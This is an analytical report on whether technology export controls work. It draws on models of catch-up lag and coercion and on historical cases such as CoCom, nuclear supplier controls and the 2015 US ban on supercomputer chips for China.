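The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real country. A follower is 3 years behind the frontier, which is the best technology anyone has, and keeps pace with it. If a year of frontier progress counts as one unit, the follower's pace is 1.0 and the gap stays at 3. Controls then cut its pace to 0.6 for four years. It loses 0.4 of a year every year, so the gap becomes

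3 + 4 × (1.0 − 0.6) = 4.6 years.

After year 4, the follower's pace changes, either because the controls end or the follower has adapted to them. The table shows the gap in years for three possible later paces.

| Year | Later pace 1.2 | Later pace 1.0 | Later pace 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| 12 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| 15 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 5.7 |

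At a pace of 1.0, the follower has found substitutes good enough to keep up again, but the controls have permanently delayed it by 1.6 years. At 0.9, it continues to fall behind, as it might if lost experience made each new generation harder to develop. At 1.2, perhaps because its own suppliers have flourished in a protected market, it regains its original position after eight more years and then improves on it.

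In year 5, the gaps are 4.4, 4.6 and 4.7 years, so an evaluator would have trouble telling these cases apart, and the controls would look successful in all three. In year 15, the follower with the pace of 1.2 is only 2.4 years behind, and the controls look counterproductive. If it maintained that pace, it would catch up with the leader in year 27.

Even then, the controls may still have been worthwhile. For twelve years, the leader had a larger lead than it would have had without them. If every year counts equally, the later losses do not cancel out these gains until about year 22. Someone who thinks a brief lead in AI could be decisive would give the early years much more weight, while someone worried about industrial strength in the 2040s would give them less.

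This comparison also assumes that the gap would have stayed at 3 years without the controls. Suppose instead that the follower's own industrial policy would have raised its pace to 1.1 from the start. Without the controls, the gap would then have narrowed to 1.5 years by year 15, so an actual gap of 2.4 years would mean that the controls were still holding the follower back by 0.9 years.

The gap also depends on the leader's pace. If lost sales slowed the frontier from 1.0 to 0.95 after year 4, a follower with a pace of 1.0 would narrow the gap without getting any faster. But the gap would take 32 years to return to 3, so a small cut in the leader's research matters much less than a change in the follower's pace from 1.0 to 1.2.

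The gap in the table is what *Agreements Have a Clock* calls calendar lag, the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The paper also defines catch-up time, the time the leader could stop and still be ahead. The two can differ widely. With a gap of 4.6 years, a follower moving at 1.2 would catch a stationary leader in 3.8 years, while one still moving at 0.6 would need 7.7. A government that wanted to use its lead to pause development should therefore consider the follower's speed as well as its position.

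### Weaponised interdependence

Political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain the leader's ability to deny technology with their theory of weaponised interdependence. Trade, finance and data flow between countries through a few central points, such as a payments system or the only maker of a certain machine. A government with legal authority over one of these points can watch what passes through it or cut a rival off from it.

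The theory requires a network with few routes around its centre, a government able to give orders to the companies at that centre, and a rival that needs what passes through it. In a book on chokepoints, Mertens distinguishes four kinds: platforms, know-how, fixed capital and market access. The kind of chokepoint affects who can use it and whether the target can escape it. For example, a rival can in principle finance a new factory, but a new payments platform is of little use until many people have joined it.

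Farrell and Newman's theory explains tactical effectiveness well, and Goswami notes that it also predicts a decline, because repeated coercion breaks up the global system and the alternative networks that replace it weaken the coercing state's position. In the worked example, the theory predicts that the follower's pace would recover, but not when, or whether it would ever exceed 1.0.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* treats time as the greatest problem for export controls as a weapon, because targets adapt and the coalition weakens. The leading state is tempted to restrict trade beyond the chokepoint itself. Its partners then lose more trade and become less willing to enforce the rules, so the coalition may stop cooperating long before the chokepoint disappears.

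The Stimson Center's objection is more basic: American policymakers adopted the idea of chokepoints without testing it. It traces the idea to articles that Carrick Flynn and Saif Khan wrote in 2020, and says nobody has defined the term clearly. Two Stanford engineers use "choke point" and "leading position" interchangeably. But a company that leads a market may still be easy to replace, and only a supplier that is hard to replace gives a government much power.

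### Models of coercion

In three recent papers, the economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger turn these ideas into formal models. They study what they call hegemons, countries that can make demands of others because those others depend on them so heavily.

*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models how much a hegemon can demand. A target complies as long as it would lose less by complying than by being cut off from what the hegemon supplies. Threats to withhold an input are most powerful when many firms use it, it adds a lot of value, and it has poor substitutes. A hegemon gets the most power by combining threats, for instance by telling a foreign bank that it will lose access to both dollars and American technology if it refuses any one demand.

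In this model, threats work, so the target usually keeps its access. When Washington cuts off China's supply of a chip immediately, it gives up some of the bargaining power of a threat to directly limit what China can build.

Targets can also prepare for coercion. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models governments that expect pressure from a hegemon and, before it makes its demands, subsidise domestic alternatives or restrict the use of foreign ones. In the simplest version, which concerns financial services, every country cuts itself off from the hegemon completely, and all of them end up poorer than they would have been without coercion.

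The hegemon can avoid some of this by promising to limit its threats, for example through an international organisation. Other countries then have less reason to prepare for them, and the hegemon keeps more of its power. On this view, restricting one item can weaken the hegemon's hold over many other items, because governments that were never the target start to wonder whether they will be next.

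The paper also finds that power rises very steeply as the hegemon's control of an input approaches 100 percent. A standard production function of the kind used in the paper shows why. If a buyer loses suppliers that accounted for a share *s* of its spending on an input, the cost of the input is multiplied by

(1 − *s*)^(−1/(*ε* − 1)),

where *ε* measures how easily one supplier's product can stand in for another's. With *ε* = 3, losing suppliers with 95 percent of spending makes the input about 4.5 times as expensive. At 85 percent the figure is 2.6. Between 50 and 40 percent it barely changes, from 1.4 to 1.3.

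A target that gets just the first tenth of its supply from a safe source may remove a large part of the hegemon's power, which is one reason an early effect could fade quickly. For the same reason, the last few allied suppliers are very valuable to the side imposing the controls. However, a country with a modest supply of chips can withstand coercion and still have far too few to compete in AI.

### Containment, or more trade?

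China is a target of technology denial, but it also competes with the United States for influence over other countries. *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models this competition, with chips and AI as its main example. Each country makes chips and first decides how far to restrict sales of them to the other. Each then uses both countries' chips to produce AI, sells the AI to the rest of the world, and threatens to withdraw it if customers refuse its demands.

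Suppose a third country earns 10 if it can buy AI from both hegemons and 6 if it can buy only from China. The United States can demand concessions worth up to 4. It then restricts chip sales, and Chinese AI gets worse. The third country now earns 9 with both suppliers and 4 with China alone, so the United States can demand up to 5. If it has lost less than 1 in chip profits, the restriction has paid off. (These numbers are invented to show the reasoning.)

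This kind of containment makes sense when the two countries' AI products are close substitutes, because a better Chinese product then gives other countries an alternative to the American one. If the products serve quite different purposes, the two countries are better off trading. The United States might even encourage other countries to buy Chinese AI, since Chinese companies would then order more American chips.

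The paper's basic model omits most of what matters in the long run. Each country begins with a fixed stock of its own chips, and each unit of AI requires a fixed quantity of chips from each country. Chinese companies therefore cannot replace American chips with Chinese ones, and Chinese engineers cannot learn to make better ones. Lost sales reduce American profits but do not affect American research. The model specifies the order of moves but not how much time passes, so it can explain why a government would want to contain a rival but cannot show that the containment would last.

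Becko and O'Connor (2024) recommend nearly the opposite in *Strategic (Dis)Integration*. They argue that a country that expects to use trade as a weapon later should use peacetime to encourage its rival to build the kinds of factories and equipment that make the rival's prices sensitive to trade once a conflict starts. When they apply this to the United States and China, the best American policy promotes trade in both directions, especially in consumer goods.

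The two recommendations differ partly because they assume different goals. In *The Great Game*, the United States wants power over third countries, and a strong China gets in the way. In Becko and O'Connor's work, the United States wants power over China itself, and China has little to lose from a cutoff if it hardly trades with America. Their result is also a weak argument for selling advanced chips to China, because it concerns trade in general. The largest part of that trade is consumer goods, which don't help train AI models as chips do.

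Liu and colleagues argue that such long-term strategies have to allow for the effect of export controls on the target's incentive to innovate. A country might spend ten years building up its rival's dependence, then lose most of that dependence within a few years of using it. The rival might also start reducing its dependence before then. In *Strategic Resilience*, Becko and O'Connor study a small country that expects a larger partner to use trade against it. At some levels of political disagreement, the small country subsidises equipment that would be useful if trade stopped. When the disagreement is somewhat greater, it adds further subsidies that are economically costly but prevent the larger partner from coercing it.

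### The Takshashila matrix

Policymakers rarely have the data to use a formal model. Goswami, of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, offers a simpler guide. It sorts denial regimes by how much of the supply chain the imposing country controls and how well other suppliers cooperate.

| | High allied cooperation | Low allied cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **High supply-chain control** | "Iron Gate": nuclear technology. Most effective. | "Fragile Bloc": supercomputers. Moderately effective. |
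| **Low supply-chain control** | "Paper Wall": the Australia Group's biotechnology controls. Limited effect. | "Hollow Threat": encryption in the 1990s. Least effective. |

Encryption is the worst case for technology denial. The United States tried to limit exports of strong encryption by treating it as a munition, but competent programmers anywhere could write their own because encryption is mathematics. Biotechnology controls left gaps despite wide international support, because so many laboratories could make the materials.

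A second matrix classifies target countries by their own research ability and their access to other partners. Goswami considers a country with both, such as India in space technology, the most likely to emerge stronger. A country with neither, such as North Korea in advanced chips, may have to give up. The two matrices have to be read together, because Goswami puts nuclear controls in the most effective category but also says that India eventually mastered the whole nuclear fuel cycle, after decades of delay and at great expense.

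The categories leave out time, and it is not always obvious which one a case belongs in. Goswami first puts the American chip controls on China among regimes with high supply-chain control and poor cooperation, but later treats coordination between the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea as good enough to pass the suggested threshold of 70 percent of world capacity. Goswami offers that figure only as an illustration, but the choice of category determines whether the regime is rated moderately or highly effective.

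Goswami expects China to reach parity in chips within about a decade because it has strong research, plenty of money and opponents who are not fully united. The follower in the worked example, which is 4.6 years behind, would need a pace of 1.46 to reach parity in ten years. The same advantages are just as consistent with a pace of 1.1, at which catching up would take 46 years.

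## The Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc

CoCom lasted 45 years, long enough for historians to study its long-term effects, but they still disagree about whether it worked. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, conclude that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", despite constant trouble with enforcement. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, by the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno in the Texas National Security Review, argues that the answer depends on the goal. CoCom plainly failed to stop the Soviet Union from remaining a military rival. The West did keep its lead in military technology, but it is hard to say how much of that lead came from the controls.

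### How CoCom worked

CoCom was a "gentlemen's agreement" with no treaty, because some member governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. Its members were the United States, Japan and every NATO ally except Iceland, and Australia joined in 1989. Delegates met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of restricted goods, which included computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machines as well as arms. Any member could block a decision, and each government enforced the lists under its own laws.

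ChinCom, a sister committee of CoCom, applied a stricter embargo to China because of the Korean War. CoCom absorbed ChinCom in 1957, according to the Jamestown Foundation (2023).

National laws left gaps in the embargo. Some members could block the export of a machine but not of the technical data that went with it. Galeev and Sastry note that only the United States controlled re-exports, so a French machine could reach Moscow through a neutral country such as Austria.

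A member that wanted to sell a restricted item could ask for an exception by arguing that the item no longer mattered militarily or that the buyer was unlikely to use it militarily. During détente, the easing of Cold War tensions in the 1970s, members asked for thousands of exceptions a year. The United States was among the most eager applicants. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. As Washington asked for more exceptions, the other members did too.

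### Why the lists grew

Lind and Mastanduno think CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had agreed on a fairly narrow list. But almost any civilian technology can help an army indirectly, so officials who wanted to add an item could always find a reason, and a crisis gave them the political support. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979 with trucks from the Kama River plant, which used Western equipment that nobody had considered strategic. Washington then pressed its allies to restrict ordinary personal computers too.

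American presidents also used export licences to reward or punish Soviet behaviour, which annoyed allies who had agreed only to a military embargo. Members of Congress publicised sales that seemed to have helped the Soviet military, so officials had good reason to refuse a licence when in doubt. In 1984 the Defense Department was still insisting on controls for personal computers that, *The Economist* wrote, "could be bought by anybody at a thousand different places".

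Members sometimes shortened the lists, and the American list shrank in the early 1970s. But it was easier to add an item in a crisis than to remove one afterwards. In 1987 a National Academy of Sciences panel complained that the United States was still controlling goods that the Soviets could already make or buy elsewhere. Steve Gould, a consultant to the panel, says in *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls* that the procedure for removing such goods had no time limits, and that the Defense Department had "really sat on that process". This pattern of easy additions and slow removals is a better precedent for Sullivan's "small yard" than endless growth.

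### The Bucy Report

In 1976 a Pentagon task force chaired by J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, tried to shift the focus of export controls from products to know-how. For its report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), four groups of engineers and officials studied airframes, jet engines, scientific instruments and semiconductors. All four concluded that controlling know-how mattered more.

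The task force ranked 17 ways technology passes from one country to another. The most effective were turnkey factories (complete plants that the seller hands over ready to run), licences that included extensive teaching, and joint ventures. Product sales, brochures and trade exhibits ranked near the bottom. In general, the more actively the seller taught the buyer, the more the buyer learned. The engineers thought that taking a finished product apart rarely showed anyone how to make it.

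They therefore wanted Washington to approve most product sales quickly and spend its time on the few deals from which the Soviets would learn something. The exception was "keystone" equipment, which they thought still needed strict control. If a Soviet factory had every machine it needed for a production line except one, selling it that machine could be as useful to it as selling it the whole line.

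Restricting exports of know-how was an early attempt to limit the Soviet bloc's long-run capability. A computer becomes obsolete, but people who have learned to make computers can make better ones and train others. The Defense Science Board stressed that a government cannot take know-how back once a company has released it.

Even so, the task force did not expect controls to preserve every lead. It measured success by "lead time", the number of years by which the United States was ahead, and considered this highly perishable. If both countries are improving the same technology in small steps, knowledge spreading from the leader narrows the gap with or without controls. Controls can protect a "revolutionary" advance, one that departs from existing practice, for longer because few people understand it and its owners know it is worth guarding. The report contrasted the "short-term effectiveness"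 of controls on gradual improvements with their longer effectiveness on revolutionary advances, which is close to the distinction between tactical and strategic effectiveness.

According to *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, keeping a technological gap of at least one generation became the main goal of American controls in the 1970s. The Pentagon took up Bucy's idea about know-how, but this did not produce the expected shorter list. Officials instead drew up a Military Critical Technologies List covering fifteen broad fields, including software, sensors and computer networking. The reform gave Washington reasons to control more because, although officials can often tell military products from civilian ones, much the same know-how goes into making a civilian computer as a military one.

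### How far behind were the Soviets?

Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export controls and had served on Bucy's task force, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. If he was right, the controls probably accounted for only part of that lead.

The most famous estimate came seven years later, in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). According to the white paper, the Western lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years, largely because the Soviets had acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment. Lind and Mastanduno say the analysis relied on documents from an engineer in the KGB department that stole technology.

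Other estimates from the same decade are hard to reconcile with this one. A national intelligence estimate, released in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put the Soviets about five years behind in technology for future weapons and as much as 15 years behind in some kinds of computing. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology*, based on information up to November 1984, predicted that the American lead in computers would grow slightly. Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* cites a 1986 CIA estimate for semiconductors, and the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* gives the academy panel's figure for technology as a whole.

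| Year | Source | Field | Lead in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Mountain | Electronics | 2–5 |
| 1983 | CIA release | Future weapons | About 5, but up to 15 in some computing |
| 1984 | CIA | General-purpose computers | 3 to more than 10 |
| 1985 | Office of the Secretary of Defense | Microelectronics | 4–6, down from 10–12 |
| 1986 | CIA, cited by Merton | Semiconductors | 8–9 |
| 1987 | Academy panel, in the Los Angeles Times | Technology in general | 5–10 |

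The 1985 and 1986 figures are the strangest pair because the CIA may have produced both. Robert Gates, a senior CIA official, sent someone a copy of the white paper and remarked that its authors were not identified but that "you may find the graphics and style familiar" (Gates, in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*).

The difference matters greatly for the long run. If the lead fell from 11 years to 5 in a decade, the Soviets were advancing 1.6 times as fast as the West and, at that pace, would have caught up in about eight more years. If it fell only to 8.5, they were advancing 1.25 times as fast and would have needed another 34 years. One estimate may describe the best Soviet technology and the other the industry as a whole. The Pentagon also had a reason to publish the more alarming number, because it wanted stricter controls.

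In the white paper, the Office of the Secretary of Defense expected the gap to widen, although the Soviets had been closing it. The Soviets had copied Intel's 8080A processor so closely that they imitated its part number. But newer chips had hundreds of thousands of connections, and a copyist had to trace them, work out what they did and then master a more complicated manufacturing process.

### What the estimates say about the controls

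All the figures in the table describe the actual gap, which could be large because the controls worked or because the Soviet economy was weak.

The share of Western technology that the Soviets got through their intelligence services doesn't measure how much they failed to get, though people often cite it as proof that CoCom failed. In 1982 John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, put the share at about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology that the Soviets had. The 1985 white paper gave 60 to 70 percent for everything that the main Soviet collection programme acquired, and about 90 percent for the most valuable items. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* gives about 70 percent for the most significant items. A high share could even mean that the controls had made it difficult to buy things legally. About 90 percent of the documents that the Soviets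 collected each year were unclassified.

There is better evidence that the controls were costly to the Soviet Union. Each year the Soviet military industries gave their collectors a list of Western technology to acquire, and the collectors obtained about a third of it. Moscow set aside roughly half a billion rubles a year, worth about $1.4 billion, to buy single examples of Western equipment and documents. The Defense Department estimated that the Soviet military would have saved between $500 million and $1 billion a year with the technology it was denied. The United States would then have had to spend an extra $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion on defence to match the Soviet gains.

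The academy panel thought the controls cost the American economy at least $9 billion a year. So even if the Defense Department's numbers were right and referred to extra spending every year, it is unclear whether the controls were worth it.

Experts who directly assessed the embargo's effect were cautious. Philip Hanson, a British economist, concluded in his 1981 study that it was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capability, because it helped delay progress. In its 1986 report, the CIA called export controls only "possibly" a cause of the semiconductor gap and mainly blamed Soviet production and management. Both conclusions can be right, since Hanson was writing about the military and the CIA about one industry. Neither could say how many years the embargo set the Soviet Union back.

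### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that CoCom had banned, and Kongsberg, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controls. The Norwegian paperwork described the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and the Japanese paperwork described them as older models that were not on CoCom's list. Galeev and Sastry report that the suppliers kept updating the software at the Soviet site until 1984.

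The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad, where they cut propellers smooth enough to make Soviet submarines much quieter and harder for NATO to track. American intelligence analysts noticed the new propellers in 1987, and the United States punished both companies.

Violations of the CoCom embargo made further violations easier to justify. Toshiba at first turned the Soviets down, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment. The French government later excused those sales by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the CoCom limits and that CoCom "did not work very well".

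The case is evidence both for and against the embargo. The Soviets had never made such advanced propellers before, which suggests that denial had been holding them back. But a sale worth only $17 million undid much of that effect, and the shipyard could keep cutting propellers for years. Merton is sceptical of a $30 billion estimate connected with the case, because it relied mainly on a claim that the United States would have to replace its entire nuclear submarine fleet.

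The United States also responded by imposing very tight controls on its own machine tool makers. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* blames the controls for driving most of these companies out of business. The controls were probably not the only cause, since Japanese competition was already hurting American toolmakers.

### Could the Soviet economy use what it got?

Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet Union lagged mainly because its economy could not absorb foreign technology. If so, CoCom's embargo explains little of the lag. Soviet managers had to meet quotas, and installing a new machine interrupted production and put that year's quota at risk. They also had no competitors to push them to modernize.

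Soviet organisations also hindered each other. Galeev and Sastry found that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all try to acquire the same IBM computer, sometimes outbidding one another.

A good way to test this explanation is to look at an industry that could buy Western equipment openly. If the embargo was the main problem, that industry should have caught up. British companies exported chemical equipment to the Soviet Union, and Hanson found that the imports led to continuing dependence on the West. The managers of one plant made the suppliers rewrite an instruction as "open valve A using both hands, three times counterclockwise". Years after Xerox had sold the Soviets 4,000 photocopiers, a 1975 survey found that many stood unused and that 85 percent of design offices still copied drawings by hand. (Photocopiers are a slightly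 unfair example, because the Soviet authorities guarded them closely for fear of underground publishing.)

This is strong evidence that the Soviet economy would have lagged without any embargo, but weaker evidence about weapons. The Soviet military had priority for money, equipment and scientists, and Lind and Mastanduno accept that it was reasonably good at innovation. In the early 1980s, more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year benefited from Western hardware or documents. The Soviets estimated that papers on the American F-18 fighter saved them five years in developing a radar. Soviet officials had reasons to exaggerate such savings, but even half the claimed savings would mean that the military could use what it stole.

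The embargo may also have caused some of the trouble with absorption. A factory that bought a computer legally could call the manufacturer when it broke, while one with a smuggled computer often had unreliable manuals and nobody to ask. Bad management and the embargo could therefore both be to blame when a smuggled machine stood idle.

Most plausibly, central planning explains most of the gap in the civilian economy, and the embargo somewhat widened the gap in military electronics. This fits Hanson's "probably". If so, CoCom's long-run effect depended on a weakness that the West had not created.

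### What carries over to China

Lind and Mastanduno argue that technology denial will be harder against China than it was against the Soviet Union. The Soviet bloc never accounted for more than 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and can retaliate by withholding critical minerals. The Jamestown Foundation points out that the Soviet bloc also cut itself off from the West, which made enforcement easier. CoCom's decisions applied to every member at once, whereas Washington now negotiates with governments one at a time, and Chinese companies stockpile equipment during the talks.

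Allies quarrelled even under the better conditions of the Cold War. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher said "we have been deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their companies to carry on, and Washington eventually backed down. For this reason, Lind and Mastanduno oppose a formal successor to CoCom, which they think would force countries such as South Korea to choose sides. Galeev and Sastry instead want stronger multilateral institutions, arguing that CoCom succeeded as far as it did because other countries cooperated.

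China differs from the Soviet Union most in how well it absorbs foreign technology. Chinese companies have to compete, and they have learned enough from foreign technology that China now makes about 80 percent of the world's exported solar cells and a similar share of its lithium-ion batteries. China can also recruit engineers from companies such as ASML and TSMC, something the Soviet Union could rarely do. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that China both obtains restricted technology and knows how to use it, and that the controls may even speed up its progress.

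The best reply is that the technology has changed too. If Toshiba refused to sell, Soviet buyers could try French suppliers, and more than 300 firms in over 30 countries helped divert Western technology to the Soviets. Today ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, and a Chinese factory would also need its help to keep one running. Lind and Mastanduno accept that advanced chip technology is in few hands and that chokepoints work well in the short term. This reply is much stronger for machines than for chips, which are small enough for smugglers to carry.

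Denial may also work better when technology changes rapidly. The Bucy task force thought controls were most effective in such cases. The computer scientist John McCarthy argued similarly in *Control of Soviet access to computer technology* (1985) that copying a computer industry by then meant copying one new version after another, which gave the West new ways to control the process.

But a fast-moving field helps the leader only if the follower has to keep copying. China has many engineers making their own improvements, and Bucy's task force expected gaps to narrow when both sides were improving the same technology in small steps. On that reasoning, denying China EUV, a departure from earlier lithography, should have a longer-lasting effect than denying it a slightly better DUV machine.

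China's skill at absorbing technology can strengthen the case for denial as well as weaken it, because China loses more when it is refused a machine it would have used well. For example, a machine that could add 100 units to a factory's output might have added only 20 in a Soviet factory but might add 90 in a Chinese one. Refusing to sell it would have deprived the Soviet factory of 20 units. The Chinese factory would lose 90 at first, and would still lose 30 if Chinese engineers later built a substitute that added 60. China's lasting loss would be smaller than the Soviet Union's only if the substitute added more than 70.

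## Nuclear, supercomputer and wartime cases

How quickly a target can replace technology it has been denied depends on the technology as well as the target. A uranium centrifuge designed in the 1960s can still produce material for a bomb. A world-leading supercomputer, however, becomes ordinary within a few years. In wartime, a substitute is of little use to an army if it arrives after the fighting has ended.

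### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year, seven supplier countries began meeting in London to agree on common rules for nuclear exports. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published their first guidelines in 1978. Members supply the items on a "trigger list", such as reactors and enrichment equipment, only if the buyer accepts international inspections. In 1992, after inspectors discovered how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had bought for its bomb programme, the group began controlling dual-use goods as well.

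Unlike CoCom, the group included both superpowers from the start. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about much else, but neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons.

Despite the controls, India mastered the whole nuclear fuel cycle, after the decades of delay that Goswami describes. It did not test another nuclear device until 1998, but that gap is weak evidence of the controls' effect because Indian leaders chose not to test for much of that time.

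### Koch and Kemp on nuclear delay

The political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch argues in *Frustration and Delay* (2019) that supply controls are useful even when they cannot stop a weapons programme, because they frustrate and slow it, giving other policies time to work.

Libya bought centrifuge designs and parts from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network, but its own engineers struggled to use them. By December 2003, it still had no working enrichment plant. It then gave up its nuclear weapons programme after years of sanctions, months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, and the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts. Slow progress did not make Libya give up, but it meant that the talks took place before Libya had a bomb.

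R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks governments rely far too much on controlling technology. His main example is the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move towards the wall. Engineers draw off the lighter ones, which a bomb needs, and repeat the process in machine after machine. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp concludes that nearly all states could build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. He bases this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on declassified American and British government studies.

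Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with minimal resources. It also reports Kemp's view that access to technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. MIT News adds that the policies in force in 2014 would not have stopped the programmes he examined.

A country that wants a bomb only has to match an old, fixed design, while a country behind in chips has to catch a leader that keeps advancing. Better machine tools and easier access to information make a bomb easier to build every year, so a control that once delayed a country by fifteen years might later delay a similar country by only five.

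Kemp's history is stronger evidence that denial fails to stop countries permanently than that it fails to delay them. Several of the twenty countries, including Britain and the Netherlands, began work on centrifuges before the Nuclear Suppliers Group existed. We also can't tell from a country's success how much sooner it would have succeeded with foreign suppliers. Libya's trouble with parts it had already bought suggests that "nearly all states" may be an overstatement, at least for countries with little industry.

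His point about secrecy is a more serious problem for Koch. A centrifuge programme is very hard to detect, and other governments cannot use a delay if they don't know that a programme has begun. Controls help a little, because customs officials and intelligence agencies can notice suspicious orders. But the most capable countries are the hardest to detect, because they can make everything themselves and place no such orders.

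If so many states could build a bomb, something other than technology must explain why so few have. Kemp wants policy to focus on why countries want nuclear weapons. Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that sanctions help explain why countries hold back, but that most of their success is invisible because countries that depend heavily on the United States fear them and never start a programme. Those that start one anyway are mostly the countries that sanctions hurt least, so an analyst who counts only the sanctions imposed will find a long list of failures.

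Miller's argument supports Koch's case, since it suggests that at least one of the other policies works given enough time. It also means that a poor record against determined countries is not a fair test of the whole system.

### The 2015 supercomputer ban

China's Tianhe-2 was the fastest supercomputer on the Top500, a twice-yearly ranking, from June 2013 until June 2016. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university, built it with American processors, including 48,000 Intel Xeon Phi accelerators, which did most of the calculating. Its peak speed was about 55 petaflops, or 55 million billion calculations a second.

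NUDT planned to roughly double that. In July 2014, Chinese officials approved an upgrade to Intel's next generation of accelerators, Knights Landing, according to *China's HPC development in the next 5 years* (2016) by Depei Qian, who was chief scientist of China's state supercomputing projects. The next month, the US Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to supply chips for certain Chinese supercomputers. Intel applied and the department refused, the company said in *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins* (The Register, 2015).

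In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put China's National University of Defense Technology and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin on the Entity List. In its notice, *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it listed them because Tianhe-2 and an older machine were "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". Yutong Lu, deputy chief designer of the Tianhe project, denied this in an interview with Scientific Computing World. The bureau gave no advance warning, partly because listed organisations might have rushed to buy American goods first.

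The ban clearly delayed the upgrade, but the length of the delay depends on which plan is the baseline. HPCwire (2013) reported that the original plan was to reach 100 petaflops by 2015. That was probably never realistic, since officials did not approve the second phase until mid-2014 and Intel did not launch Knights Landing until June 2016. TOP500's *China Will Deploy Exascale Prototype This Year* gives 2016 as the target for the Intel version.

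NUDT replaced the Intel accelerator with its own, the Matrix-2000. By September 2017 it had installed only a quarter of the upgrade and hoped to finish in November, according to HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator, Boast 94 Petaflops Peak* (2017). So the ban probably delayed the project by one to two years.

Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who helps compile the Top500, wrote in a report quoted by HPCwire that the Matrix-2000 performed at about the same level as Intel's Knights Landing. This is rather generous, because the Chinese chip had a peak speed of 2.46 teraflops (thousandths of a petaflop) and Intel's reached 3.46. Still, the Matrix-2000 was twice as fast as the accelerator it replaced. The upgraded machine kept 35,584 Intel central processors, but the Chinese accelerators supplied about 92 percent of its peak speed.

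It is less clear that the ban caused NUDT to develop the Matrix-2000. Dongarra said NUDT took about two years after the embargo to design and build it. But Lu presented the accelerator at a conference in July 2015 and expected to have it running within a year. The Next Platform's *China Intercepts U.S. Restrictions with Homegrown Supercomputer Chips* inferred that work must have begun some time before. The later delays weaken that inference because they suggest the chip was less advanced in 2015 than the schedule implied.

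### TaihuLight was already under way

In April 2016 a different Chinese team delivered Sunway TaihuLight to the supercomputing centre in Wuxi, which was not on the American list. TaihuLight used only Chinese processors and had a peak speed of 125 petaflops. It reached 93 petaflops on Linpack, the test that determines the Top500 ranking, nearly three times Tianhe-2's score.

The dates don't fit the common claim that TaihuLight proves the ban backfired. Its processor, the SW26010, has 260 cores, of which 4 manage the work and 256 do most of the calculating. *The Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2016) refers readers to an earlier paper for the chip's general design. That paper, *Cooperative Computing Techniques for a Deeply Fused and Heterogeneous Many-Core Processor Architecture* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2015), describes a working prototype with the same 4 and 256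 cores, which the team had built from reprogrammable chips.

The journal received the paper on 13 November 2013, nine months before the Commerce Department contacted Intel. The team could have added the prototype when it revised the paper in October 2014, but that revision still came four months before the ban.

| Date | Tianhe-2 upgrade | TaihuLight |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | | Designers submit the paper on the chip's architecture |
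| July 2014 | Officials approve the upgrade with Intel chips | |
| August 2014 | Washington tells Intel it needs a licence | |
| February 2015 | NUDT and three centres go on the Entity List | |
| Mid-2015 | NUDT presents its own accelerator | Programmers start work on a pilot system |
| April 2016 | | Builders deliver the machine |
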